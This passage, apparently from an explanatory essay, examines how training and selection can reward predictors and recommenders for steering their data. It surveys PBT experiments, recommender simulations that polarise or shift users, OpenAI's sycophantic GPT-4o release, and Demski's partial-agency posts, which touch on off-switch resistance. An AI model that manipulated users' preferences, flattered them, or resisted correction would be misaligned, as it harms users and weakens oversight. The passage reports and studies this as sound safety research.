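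PBT is not generally far-sighted, however. Jaderberg and colleagues call it "inherently greedy", and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) shows how this can harm results. People training an image classifier usually keep the learning rate high for a long time and then lower it. Lowering it early improves accuracy immediately but harms the final result. PBT lowered it early, and the resulting networks averaged 71.7% accuracy on the ImageNet image collection, compared with 76.6% for a schedule that experts had tuned by hand.

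In both unit tests, by contrast, the benefit arrives after a single step, soon enough for a greedy outer loop to reward it. A recommender whose accuracy dropped for months before its audience became more predictable would score poorly in every comparison during that time, and PBT would probably overwrite it before the benefit arrived. So the finding that shorter intervals cause more failures may not hold for slower kinds of influence, where a longer interval would give the benefit time to appear.

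Dalibard and Jaderberg changed PBT to correct this greediness. Their version rates some groups of learners by how fast they improve when they train with another group's hyperparameters, and it reached 76.5% on the same task. The images in that experiment don't respond to the classifier's predictions, so the classifier has no incentive to steer them. But the same change could make an outer loop more likely to keep a learner whose steering improves its results only slowly.

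### Testing each explanation separately

Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, each with only one of the two proposed mechanisms.

To test the effect of the longer horizon, the researchers replaced population-based training (PBT) with an outer loop of REINFORCE, which adjusts the learner's parameter to increase the sum of its rewards over the last interval. The inner loop still optimized only the immediate reward. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

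The interval matters because of the reward structure. Over an interval of T steps, defecting at every step gains T/2 from the actions themselves and loses 1 on each of the T − 1 steps that follow a defection within the interval. The net gain is therefore 1 − T/2, which is 1/2 for an interval of one step, zero for two steps, and negative for anything longer. With an interval of one step, the outer loop has the same incentive as the inner loop and further reinforces defection.

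REINFORCE doesn't benefit from the correlation that PBT exploits, because it compares the actions of one learner with a given parameter. While that parameter is fixed, whether the learner cooperates now is independent of whether it cooperated on the previous step. PBT compares learners with different parameters, and those learners tend to inherit different states.

To test the correlation, Krueger and colleagues removed the outer loop and trained a single learner by Q-learning with a discount rate of zero. The learner chose an action at random on 10% of steps and otherwise chose the action with the higher estimated reward. In 3 of 5 runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though nothing in the procedure gave weight to later rewards.

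If the learner were equally likely to have cooperated or defected before each action, its estimates would be the column averages in the table, 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would settle on defecting. But the learner usually repeats its favoured action, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while much of its defection follows defection and earns −1/2.

When a learner in such a run cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 1/2, so its estimate for defecting rises until it overtakes the one for cooperating and the learner switches. The first defection after the switch earns 1/2 again, but the next ones earn −1/2 each, so the estimate for defecting falls and the learner returns to cooperating. Both estimates stay near −0.07.

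This figure fits the observed behaviour. For both averages to be −0.07, about 93% of cooperative actions and about 43% of defections must follow cooperation. Since the learner switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, it must cooperate about 86% of the time.

The Q-learning result is more fragile than the PBT result. Krueger and colleagues had to start the learner in the cooperative state and give it one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, which earned −1/2. Without this favourable start, the learner always ended up defecting. Even with it, only 10 of 30 runs in a larger set led to lasting cooperation. The cooperation persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, but they note that they have no proof it would continue forever.

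So the controls support both explanations, but they don't measure how much each contributes to the failures under PBT. They also show that a discount rate of zero isn't enough to make a learner myopic. At that setting, REINFORCE learns to defect, but Q-learning can learn to defect or cooperate, depending on how it starts and on chance.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. With 10 learners, each takes 10 steps to return to the same copy. If the outer loop acts more often than that, it does so before a learner can benefit from anything it did there.

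Swapping changes which learners PBT selects in a population of one constant cooperator and nine constant defectors. Without swapping, the cooperator earns 0 on each step after the first and each defector earns −1/2, so PBT copies the cooperator. With swapping, the cooperator always enters an environment that a defector has just left, so it earns −1. The defector that follows the cooperator earns 1/2, and the other eight each earn −1/2, so PBT overwrites the cooperator and copies defectors.

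Swapping thus transfers the benefit of cooperation from the cooperator to a competitor. In the supervised test, a learner that predicts above 0.5 for y₂ likewise takes the 0.25 penalty itself and reduces another learner's loss. In both tests, context swapping reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly its level without an outer loop. It also worked for the REINFORCE outer loop, and it prevented the Q-learning runs from settling on cooperation.

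The exception was PBT with small populations and short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of one, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. A possible reason is that PBT overwrites two of the ten learners at every step, so most of the population may descend from one ancestor within a few dozen steps. A learner would then usually follow a close relative into each copy of the environment, and a cooperator would tend to benefit from a relative's cooperation, which would restore some of the correlation that swapping is meant to break. Chance also has more effect in a small population, where a few lucky copies can spread a policy that selection would otherwise remove.

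Context swapping works only if the copies of the environment don't influence each other. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but the five towns would influence each other if depositors read newspapers from neighbouring towns.

Even with fully separate towns, context swapping wouldn't stop selection from favouring the 95% forecast. If the developer moved each of the five systems to a different town every week, the system that printed 95% would still make that week's outcome more certain and so improve its own score. Context swapping addresses only influence whose benefit comes after the learner has moved on, as in the two unit tests.

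## Does the effect appear outside minimal test problems?

In the unit tests, a learner has only one or two parameters, and all the benefit of steering comes one step later. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, which is closer to a real product. Its recommender predicts which article each visitor will click. They describe the simulation as an extremely crude picture of reality, but its audience changes gradually over hundreds of recommendations, as a real audience might.

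### The simulated news site

The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty score, which determines how often users of that type visit, and ten interest scores, which determine what they click. At each step, the software draws a visitor and gives the recommender the visitor's type. The recommender, a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, outputs a probability for each article type. The software draws one article from those probabilities and puts it at the top of the page. The visitor clicks an article, and the network takes a supervised gradient step towards predicting that click.

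The top article then changes the type's loyalty by 0.03 times the type's interest in that article, so users who see things they like come back more often. It also raises the type's interest in the article by 0.003, which imitates the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. The software then rescales the type's ten interest scores so that their squares add up to 1.

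A visitor's click depends only on the interests the visitor arrived with, so a recommendation cannot affect the click used to score it. As in the unit tests, recommendations have influence only through the data channel.

The two changes happen at very different speeds. Showing a type its favourite article a hundred times can add up to 3 to its loyalty, which makes it about 20 times as likely to visit relative to a type whose loyalty hasn't changed. A type that starts out equally interested in all ten topics has a score of about 0.32 for each, and a hundred recommendations of one topic raise that score to only about 0.56. (These figures follow from the published update rules.)

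Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Every trial had 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site and the same starting audience. In the PBT trials, an outer loop compared the learners' accuracy every ten steps to decide which ones to copy. It didn't tune any hyperparameters, so any difference between the two sets of trials came from the copying alone.

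PBT raised accuracy faster. It also made both the mix of users and their interests change faster, and it made interests change more overall. The mix of users typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues continued the runs past that point to check that the extra change from PBT wasn't temporary.

Krueger and colleagues stress that the experiment's update rules guarantee that any recommender will change its users. The experiment can therefore show only that an outer loop affects how fast and how much users change. It provides no evidence that real audiences respond this way.

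### Is the extra change due to steering?

The audience could change faster just because the recommender learns faster. A recommender that has learned what its visitors like will show them articles they like, which makes them more loyal. One that learns quickly will therefore change its audience sooner, even if nothing rewards it for doing so.

To allow for this, Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same accuracy. They measured the change in interests by the angle between a type's old and new interest scores, and the change in the mix of users by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The PBT learners changed their users less than the others did at low accuracy, and more only when accuracy was above about 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive that PBT reveals.

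That reading is plausible, but the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of steering from the effect of time. Learners trained with PBT reach high accuracy sooner, so they spend more of the run at high accuracy while changes to their users keep accumulating. Some of the excess above 60% may come from these later steps. The news simulation also had no control experiments like those on the prisoner's dilemma. It is therefore weaker evidence of selection for steering than the unit tests, even though it looks more realistic.

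The 60% threshold also doesn't fit the published equations. With the interest scores rescaled as described, even a type's favourite article can attract only about 24% of that type's clicks, so no recommender could predict clicks with much higher accuracy than that. The simulation presumably multiplied the scores by some factor that the paper omits. This doesn't necessarily affect the comparison between runs with and without PBT, but it is a reason not to read much into the exact threshold.

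The qualitative results held only if the site started with a roughly even mix of users and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a change in interests is more disruptive because the recommender has to revise what it has learned. If interests change too abruptly, the outer loop may have little chance to reward a learner for changing them.

Context swapping, the remedy that worked in the unit tests, had no significant effect here on the speed or extent of the change under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. This is probably because the 20 audiences become different from one another. A recommender trained on sports fans does badly when it moves to a site whose remaining visitors want politics. The unit tests avoid this problem because the best prediction or action at the current step is the same in every copy of the environment.

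In the news simulation, a population of 20, an ordinary size for PBT, was enough to speed up the change in users. This makes the simulation more relevant to practice than the unit tests, where failures were frequent only with large populations.

### Recommenders that plan over a user's future

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulate a recommender trained to maximise a user's clicks over a sequence of 30 political posts. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulated "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. When users see posts from the opposing side, they become more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research suggesting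 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

They trained the recommender by Q-learning on five users with different politics. With left-leaning users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. It spent the second half on left-wing posts, which the user now clicked more often. With right-leaning users it did the reverse. The centrist user's interests didn't respond to this, and the recommender mostly showed that user what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with users who weren't in the training set.

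This can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses roughly 2.4 clicks. If that raised the user's chance of clicking left-wing posts from 40% to the 75% maximum, the last 15 posts would get about 5.3 more clicks.

However, a crude policy earned similar rewards. It recommended posts at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best so far. Its random posts also polarised users a little, since some came from the other side. Q-learning still learned the manipulative policy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They had chosen the basic, non-neural form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, so even a small advantage in reward could determine what it learned. Larger systems use neural networks, which have no such guarantee.

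Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders trained with the same policy-gradient method. The short-sighted one maximised only immediate engagement, while the far-sighted one also counted later engagement. The simulated users' preferences are directions on a circle, and users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. In some regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues added these regions to create an incentive to make users more predictable.

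The far-sighted recommender moved users far from their original preferences and concentrated them in one region. The myopic one pushed them the same way, but much less. With random recommendations, users stayed more spread out and drifted towards the opposite region.

Carroll and colleagues also asked how much users would have valued the chosen items if their preferences had never changed, or had changed only as they would under random recommendations.

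| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, trained on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary far-sighted recommender got about 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but users would have found its choices worthless by their original preferences. When Carroll and colleagues added the other two measures to the far-sighted recommender's training objective, engagement fell by about 30%, and the value of its choices by users' original preferences rose sharply.

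The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. The myopic recommender, whose training ignored the future, still changed its users in ways that made them easier to satisfy. This fits the earlier point that hiding an incentive doesn't prevent the behaviour.

### Planning and selection are different routes

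In these studies, the recommender steers users because developers built later rewards into its training objective, so an auditor could find the incentive by reading it. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, any reward for later effects comes from the outer loop, and an auditor would not find it by reading the networks' loss function.

The two routes probably also differ in what behavior they can produce. Reinforcement learning over a whole session can give credit to particular recommendations, so it can build up a plan that varies with the user, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did. Selection can only act once some learner happens to steer its audience, and then only by making that learner more common. So the success of the far-sighted recommenders is little evidence of how strongly an outer loop would push a myopic one toward steering its users. In the other direction, Kasirzadeh and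 Evans object that Krueger and colleagues' simple networks trained with PBT don't represent the algorithms used in current recommenders.

The reward also matters, since a system rewarded for clicks and one rewarded for accurate predictions can have opposite incentives. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the strong-left user clicks a right-wing post 10% of the time, and may come to click a left-wing post 75% of the time. Under the quadratic scoring rule, an honest forecast of a click scores 0.82 on average for the right-wing post and about 0.63 for the left-wing one. If the system chose the posts but were rewarded for accurate forecasts, it would score best by continuing to show posts that the user ignores. Carroll and colleagues' simulation is closer to the case of a predictor rewarded for accuracy, because they designed it so that predictable users are more engaged.

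### What plays the outer loop in practice?

Ordinary development often compares whole models by their results and keeps the better ones, as an evolutionary process would, though few developers set out to build one. Developers try many hyperparameter settings and keep the best. They save checkpoints, which are versions of a network from different points in training, and choose one. They may then run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions, and release the version with better metrics.

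These comparisons can reward influence only if the models being compared can affect the data used to score them. Hyperparameter searches and checkpoint choices often use stored data, which the models can't affect. If an earlier recommender shaped the audience that produced the data, developers will choose a model that suits that audience, but the comparison won't reward a model for shaping the audience further.

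A live A/B test is different, because each version can affect the users it is tested on. Suppose a site tests two recommenders on 1,000 users each, half of them easy to predict and half hard. Version A predicts 80% of clicks correctly for the easy users and 50% for the hard ones. Version B is two percentage points worse for both kinds of user, but it annoys the hard users so much that two thirds of them leave.

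Version A's accuracy is 65%. Version B's accuracy on its remaining users is about 70.5%, so it wins the test. But version B is the worse predictor across all 1,000 users, and if developers had tested both versions on a fixed record of them, version A would have won by 65% to 63%. Developers would also notice the problem if they counted users, because version B loses a third of them. A change in what users want to click would be harder to spot, because it need not cause anyone to leave.

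The length of the test also matters, because a one-day test would mostly miss the departures in this example, while a three-month test would reward them. If the site randomly reassigned users to versions every morning, each version would serve an audience that both had shaped, so version B would keep much less of its advantage.

A single A/B test selects much less strongly than PBT. If candidates differ by chance, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. PBT also repeats its comparison every few steps. But developers may start each new version from the last winner and train it on data from users that winner has already influenced, so small effects could accumulate over years of releases. The simulations don't show how large this effect would be at the pace of real product releases.

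### A documented release decision

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published by OpenAI in May 2025, describes in unusual detail a case in which live tests favoured a bad model. On 25 April that year, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

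Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it decided to release the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

Here the release decision acted as an outer loop, and user metrics outweighed the testers' doubts. Selection through the A/B test failed to stop the flattery, but it probably didn't create it. Training on user reactions probably helped to produce it. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

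The case shows that developers can select an unwanted behaviour through live user metrics without noticing, which is one step in the argument about predictors. It doesn't show that such selection favours predictions for their effect on outcomes, because the model, like the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained, only had to please its users, not steer events.

### Measuring feedback in a deployed system

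A developer worried about a live predictor can begin by measuring whether its predictions affect outcomes. Ordinary records aren't enough. If a search engine predicts that people will click a link, shows it prominently, and then records many clicks, the prediction may have caused them, or people might have clicked anyway.

In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014), Stefan Wager, Nick Chamandy and colleagues proposed a way to test whether a system's predictions affect the data it later receives. The system adds a small random number to each prediction before anyone acts on it. The developers then check whether those numbers are related to the system's later predictions about the same items. Because the numbers were random, a systematic relationship means the earlier predictions affected the later data.

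Their pilot study used a predictive system from a working search engine, but they inserted artificial feedback into historical logs to test whether the method could find it. The pilot therefore supports the method but does not measure how much feedback real search engines have.

The same idea can estimate the slope of the outcome function f. In the concert example, where that slope is 0.2, a newspaper that randomly shifted its forecasts up or down by about 5 points would need roughly 8,400 concerts before the estimated slope was two standard errors above zero. The shifts would lower its expected score by about 0.003 per concert. A search engine makes far more than 8,400 predictions a day, but a newspaper will never forecast that many potential bank runs. The method is therefore least useful for rare events, where a wrong forecast can do great harm.

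Another approach, suggested by Carroll and colleagues, is to estimate how a new recommender would influence users before releasing it. They trained a neural network on past recommendations and users' choices, then used it to simulate how users would respond to a different recommender. In their artificial environment, the network predicted users' changing preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. With real people, developers would first have to assume how preferences lead to choices, and they could never check the inferred preferences directly.

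Detecting feedback doesn't show whether training has exploited it. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender exploits its influence if the same learning process would have produced a different policy in a hypothetical world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. A researcher can make that comparison in a simulation by switching the effect off. On a real site, the nearest substitute would be to train one version on live results and another on data it couldn't influence, then compare their recommendations. Even then, the two versions might differ because live data are more recent.

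Field studies have mostly examined whether influence exists. Krueger and colleagues cite one study in which a single exposure to a fake news story made people more likely to believe it, and another in which a recommender's suggestions to users became narrower over time. These findings make the assumptions behind the simulated news site more credible, but neither study examined whether training had rewarded the influence. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

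## Why would a learning process optimise some effects and ignore others?

A forecaster can make its forecasts more accurate by changing its beliefs to match the world or by changing the world to match its beliefs. We normally count only the first as learning. In his 2019 post *Partial Agency*, the researcher Abram Demski asks how a process that rewards accuracy can end up using one route and not the other. He calls it partial agency when a system optimises through some channels of influence and ignores others, whereas a full agent would use every channel it had.

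Prediction is only one of his examples.

| Case | What the agent optimises | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Fitting beliefs to the world | Fitting the world to beliefs |
| Acting on preferences | Changing the world to suit its preferences | Changing its preferences to suit the world |
| Steep discounting | Rewards that arrive soon | Rewards that arrive late |
| Respecting an off switch | Doing its task | Stopping people from pressing the switch |
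| Causal decision theory | What its action causes | What others had already predicted about its action |

Demski used to expect full agency in the long run, because an agent that ignores a useful way to influence the world gets less of what it wants. Attempts to engineer partial agency, such as an AI that leaves its off switch alone, would therefore tend to fail. But he noticed that partial agency is common, and that it is what we want for beliefs. He also admits that grouping these cases together is crude, since an agent that declines to rewrite its own preferences isn't obviously missing anything.

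### A strategy that enters the payoff twice

His first way of making the idea precise comes from game theory. A player's payoff is U(s, s), where the first s is the strategy the player follows and the second is what the other players know about that strategy and how they respond to it. In a Nash equilibrium, the player's strategy is the best choice for the first position when the second is held fixed. Similarly, supervised training with a stop-gradient on the outcome adjusts a forecast to improve its score while treating the outcome as fixed.

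The game of chicken shows what a player gives up by ignoring its effect on the other player's strategy. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each scores 0. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1. If both go straight, they crash and each scores −10. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time and scores −0.1 on average. Now suppose the second driver knows the first driver's strategy and responds to it as well as possible. If the first driver goes straight more than 10% of the time, the second does better to swerve. A first driver who took this effect into account would always go straight and score 1.

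Demski finds it odd that anyone would train players this way. If the other players learn a player's strategy and react to it, training that ignores their reaction leaves that player worse off in later games. Evan Hubinger, another researcher, had been calling the phenomenon myopia because each round of training rewards whatever does best within that round, even if it leads to worse results later.

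### Why steering may not pay for itself

Demski argues that supervised learning does not select for influence through later data. Suppose a network can make the next question easier by answering the current one slightly less accurately. The gradient on the second question strengthens whichever parts of the network answered it well. It does not specifically strengthen the parts that made the question easy, and the gradient on the first question has already weakened those parts because their answer was worse.

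Steering could still be reinforced if the parts of the network that do it also exploit it, since their gain on the second question could outweigh their loss on the first. *Partial Agency* describes this exception as fragile. Other parts may predict the second answer equally well without having taken the loss on the first, so they share the credit and gain influence while the steering parts lose it. Krueger and colleagues' supervised unit test is an extreme case, since one parameter does all the steering and a different one makes the prediction that benefits.

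Demski tentatively concludes that learning selects for partial agency by default. To learn, a system must do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback each time, and effects that fall outside one repetition tend to go uncredited. Reinforcement learning can credit an action for later rewards, but it usually divides experience into episodes or discounts distant rewards, which limits credit in a similar but less strict way.

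The free-rider argument doesn't apply to the bank run. There, the same forecast changes the event and earns the better score, so no other part of the network can benefit without contributing. Supervised training ignores that benefit only because of the stop-gradient.

### Does the assumption of independent data explain it?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler explanation in the comments. He imagined an ideal algorithm that sits outside the universe, simulates its whole history with an agent inside, scores the result, improves the agent and starts again. This would produce a full agent, because every effect of the agent's behaviour would count towards the final score. Real learning algorithms run inside the world and can't use whole histories as data points, so they use fragments. They usually treat each fragment as an independent draw from the same source, which leaves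 out any influence one fragment has on another.

In supervised learning, each fragment is a single question with its answer. This explains why training does not reward a prediction for making the next question easier, but not why training also ignores the prediction's influence on the answer to its own question. That influence lies within one fragment. REINFORCE can also treat forecasts of separate events as independent, yet it rewards each forecast for its effect on its own event.

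In episodic reinforcement learning, the fragment is an episode, and the explanation fits better. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned to polarise users within a session of 30 posts, where training credited later clicks to earlier recommendations. If the polarisation had increased clicks only in the next session, the same training would have given the recommender no credit for it.

For a repeated game, Shah takes the transcript of one match as the fragment. The learner then treats the opponent's policy as a fixed part of the environment and plays each match as if it were the only one. In the game of chicken, it misses the advantage of a reputation for going straight.

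Leaving an influence out of a calculation doesn't always stop it from affecting what the learner learns. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner sometimes settled on cooperation because its behaviour affected which states it encountered, so its data weren't independent.

Demski first accepted Shah's account but then decided that independence was irrelevant. His counterexample is Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. It doesn't assume that data points are independent, but he argues that it wouldn't systematically learn to steer its data.

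Suppose a shop has a 70% chance of selling out every Monday, and that publishing a forecast above 85% doesn't change this chance but makes Tuesday's sales easy to predict. A predictor considers two hypotheses, one that forecasts 90% on Mondays and one that forecasts 70%. It publishes their average, weighted by how probable it considers each, and starts with 99.9% of the weight on the 90% hypothesis. Both hypotheses predict Tuesdays equally well, but the 70% hypothesis is more accurate on Mondays, so its weight grows. After about 38 weeks, on average, the published forecast falls below 85% and no longer makes Tuesday's sales easy to predict.

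Shah replied that independence had only ever been his cleanest example, and that his broader claim was that any algorithm running inside the world must leave something out. The counterexample doesn't refute this broader claim, but the claim is much less informative because it doesn't tell a developer which effects a given algorithm will leave out. For predictors, one has to look at how the algorithm assigns credit.

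### Attempts to define myopia

About three weeks after the first post, Demski tried to define myopia in terms of weights. If an agent's decisions and rewards are numbered in order, fₙ(i) is how much decision n should value reward i. In what he calls "absolute myopia", each decision values only its own reward, so fₙ(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. For an episodic learner, the weight would be 1 for rewards in the same episode and 0 for the rest.

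He suggested calling a set of weights myopic if it is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the same rewards get different weights in different decisions and no single list could replace those weights. Under absolute myopia, the weights used today would favour giving up any amount of tomorrow's reward for a small gain today, but the weights used tomorrow would not.

An agent counts as consistent here if all its decisions agree, apart from an overall scale, about the relative value of any two future rewards, which isn't quite the everyday meaning. An agent that values a reward at 30% of the same reward one step earlier is consistent in this sense. But in the prisoner's dilemma with its past self, it gains 1/2 now by defecting and loses 1 at the next step, a loss it values at only 0.3. It would therefore defect every time, as an absolutely myopic agent would.

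The more serious gap, as Demski himself points out, is that the weights do not cover self-fulfilling prophecies. An absolutely myopic forecaster could still choose 90% over 60% for the bank run because 90% would score better.

Under his other definition, myopia is a refusal to take certain Pareto improvements, which are changes that raise some rewards and lower none. This can include refusing to choose among self-confirming forecasts based on their score. However, the definition only covers what a myopic agent fails to do, and leaves out what it optimises.

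Hubinger suggested in reply that an agent's objective should depend only on its output and not on the output's effects. Demski worried that one can rewrite any goal about the world as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output according to its expected results. Hubinger agreed and narrowed his wording to exclude objectives that depend on the output through its consequences, which is close to the stop-gradient rule. He accepted that this would still permit self-fulfilling prophecies, but he was much less concerned about them if nothing was choosing among them adversarially.

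When another reader complained that the post had left them more confused about myopia, Demski answered that he had been using the word to direct attention to a set of problems, and that any definition so far, including his own, was probably premature. *Open Problems with Myopia* later distinguished myopic training from myopic cognition, since training based only on the present reward may still produce a model that reasons further ahead.

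### The conjecture about full agency

Demski conjectured that no learning system can reach full agency, which would mean eventually learning to take every Pareto improvement. He called the conjecture vague and gave a reason to doubt it. A system that can modify itself often benefits from becoming more consistent, so if it came close to full agency, it might get the rest of the way by itself.

A commenter, almost certainly Ofer (whom Demski names in *The Credit Assignment Problem* as pressing the relevance of genetic algorithms), raised a different objection. Suppose a model must guess random labels in one round, so it can't beat chance, but if one of its parameters is large, its guesses make the next round's examples more predictable. Nothing in gradient descent pushes that parameter up, because it affects no prediction in the round where the benefit appears. He argued that an evolutionary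 algorithm would favour models in which the parameter happened to be large, since they would do better in the next round.

Demski asked why those models in particular would do better, since models with small values benefit just as much if the whole population faces the same examples. The commenter agreed that his example was confused, and in November 2019 he added a note to his original comment saying that the argument seemed incorrect. This withdrew his objection to Demski's conjecture, but nobody in the exchange proved or refuted the conjecture itself.

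The withdrawn argument looks stronger given the experiments Krueger and colleagues published the following year. Each of their learners had a separate copy of the environment, so each benefited from its own steering until context swapping removed that benefit. The commenter's mechanism therefore works, but only if the effects of each model's influence stay with that model.

### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

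"The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story in Demski's (2019) sequence on partial agency, is about a company building a machine to answer everyone's questions about the future. The characters make rival arguments that don't all rest on the same assumptions about how the machine learns.

People will act on the machine's answers, so several different answers may each come true if given. The machine must give one of them. Whether several answers could come true depends only on how people respond, so this holds for every learning algorithm.

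The founder doesn't want to build in any values, and decides that the machine should give whichever answer has the lowest expected error. The intern first imagines a dull future of stable prices and moderate politicians, then realises that something much worse might be easier to predict. Selecting the answer with the lowest expected error does depend on the algorithm, since policy gradients do this but supervised gradient descent does not.

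An engineer replies that "optimise" just means correcting the machine after each error, and the engineer's spouse, an economist, explains why such a process might not reward long-term schemes. In the economist's example, a company auctions the right to run it for one day and pays the winner according to that day's results. A bidder has a plan that loses 10 today and earns an extra 30 tomorrow. The plan would earn the company a net 20, but the bidder wouldn't profit from it, because every rival can see the extra 30 and bid for it in tomorrow's auction. This is the free-rider argument again, and it requires a process that gives credit one step at a time and lets others compete for the benefit, so it wouldn't apply to reinforcement learning over long episodes.

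The auction doesn't stop anyone from influencing a result on the same day. The story then turns to prediction markets, where a trader who can cause an unlikely event can bet on it first. Traders therefore profit by creating surprises, which is the opposite of the founder's easily predicted future. This could happen inside a predictor only if it contained competing parts that gained influence by predicting better than the others.

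The story also raises the possibility that training produces a system with aims of its own. Towards the end, the machine deliberately shapes someone's character, which somewhat reduces its short-term accuracy. One reader disliked this part because it seemed to contradict the rest. The objection is fair with respect to training incentives, since the earlier argument gives a reason to expect training to select against such behaviour. Whether it could arise anyway depends on the trained model's aims.

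John Maxwell (2019) replied to the story in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*. He thought the machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because its model of the world might include an accurate forecaster called Predict-O-Matic without recognising that the forecaster is the machine itself. This would make deliberate steering less likely, but the drift described earlier requires no self-knowledge, so such a machine could still settle on a self-confirming answer.

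### Why predictions are easier to correct than actions

*The Credit Assignment Problem* gives a more general reason why learning to predict differs from learning to act. Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback on a whole performance into changes to its parts.

Demski draws on an old dispute about classifier systems, programs made of many small competing rules, which John Holland began developing in the 1970s. Successful rules received credit and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. Parasitic rules could therefore gain credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing. A rival school judged whole sets of rules by their overall results instead of crediting rules individually. The choice between these methods is much like the choice between training a predictor step by step and selecting among whole predictors.

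Demski argues that once the outcome is known, a predictor can improve by moving its forecast towards that outcome. Someone learning to act has no such guide, because it isn't clear which of many actions produced a reward or what reward the alternatives would have brought. If a newspaper forecasts a 60% chance of a bank run and none happens, it knows that a lower forecast would have scored better against that outcome, but not whether a lower forecast would have led to the same outcome. Supervised learning corrects the forecast against the observed outcome and takes no account of how the forecast may have affected it.

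The usual solution is to learn to predict rewards and then use those predictions to improve the actions. Demski suspected that this split between predicting and acting was unavoidable. If the acting part could freely alter the predicting part, it might corrupt the predictions to make its own choices look good. On this view, full agency would depend on partial agency, because even a very capable agent needs a protected component that only fits its beliefs to the world.

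Demski called these ideas conjectural, and objections in the comments weakened them. Shah pointed out that REINFORCE learns to act without predicting anything, and that it could do so without episodes by crediting each reward to all earlier actions, with less credit for older ones. Individual updates would often be wrong, but the errors should average out. Demski first objected that this was just a poor model of which actions matter. He later accepted it as a plausible counterexample, though he thought it might require an environment that keeps returning to similar situations. The protected component may therefore make learning more efficient without being necessary, so a developer can't count on every capable system having one.

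### Hypotheses that gain by causing surprises

The last post in Demski's sequence discusses competition between parts of a predictor. Bayes' rule raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the data better than the others did, regardless of whether they made the whole mixture more accurate. Similarly, in evolution, a gene can spread by harming everyone if it harms its carriers slightly less.

Demski imagines a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are programs that can also write messages in a diagnostic log, which people read. A message that makes the world more predictable helps all the hypotheses equally, so their weights don't change. But a hypothesis gains weight if its message causes something that only it expected. Suppose a hypothesis has a weight of 0.1% and assigns a 90% chance to an odd event, while all the others assign it 1%. If its message causes the event, its weight rises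 to about 8%, and if the same thing happens again, to about 89%. The predictor as a whole gave the first event a chance of only about 1%, so it scored very badly on that event.

The starting weight in this example favours the argument, because Demski assumes people pay more attention to messages from probable hypotheses. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.1% might get no readers. He thinks the effect could also arise without a log, if the forecasts themselves influence events, but says this case is less clear.

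It is doubtful that any of this applies to neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters and doesn't keep a list of weighted hypotheses. Demski suggested that a large network might behave somewhat like a collection of competing subnetworks, which training strengthens or weakens. Hubinger wondered whether a subnetwork could come to dominate in this way by luck or would already have to be pursuing the result deliberately. Nobody in the discussion offered an experiment. The post is still a useful warning, because competition inside a predictor could make the world less predictable, and a developer who watched only for rising accuracy would miss it.

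### Does partial agency survive selection from outside?

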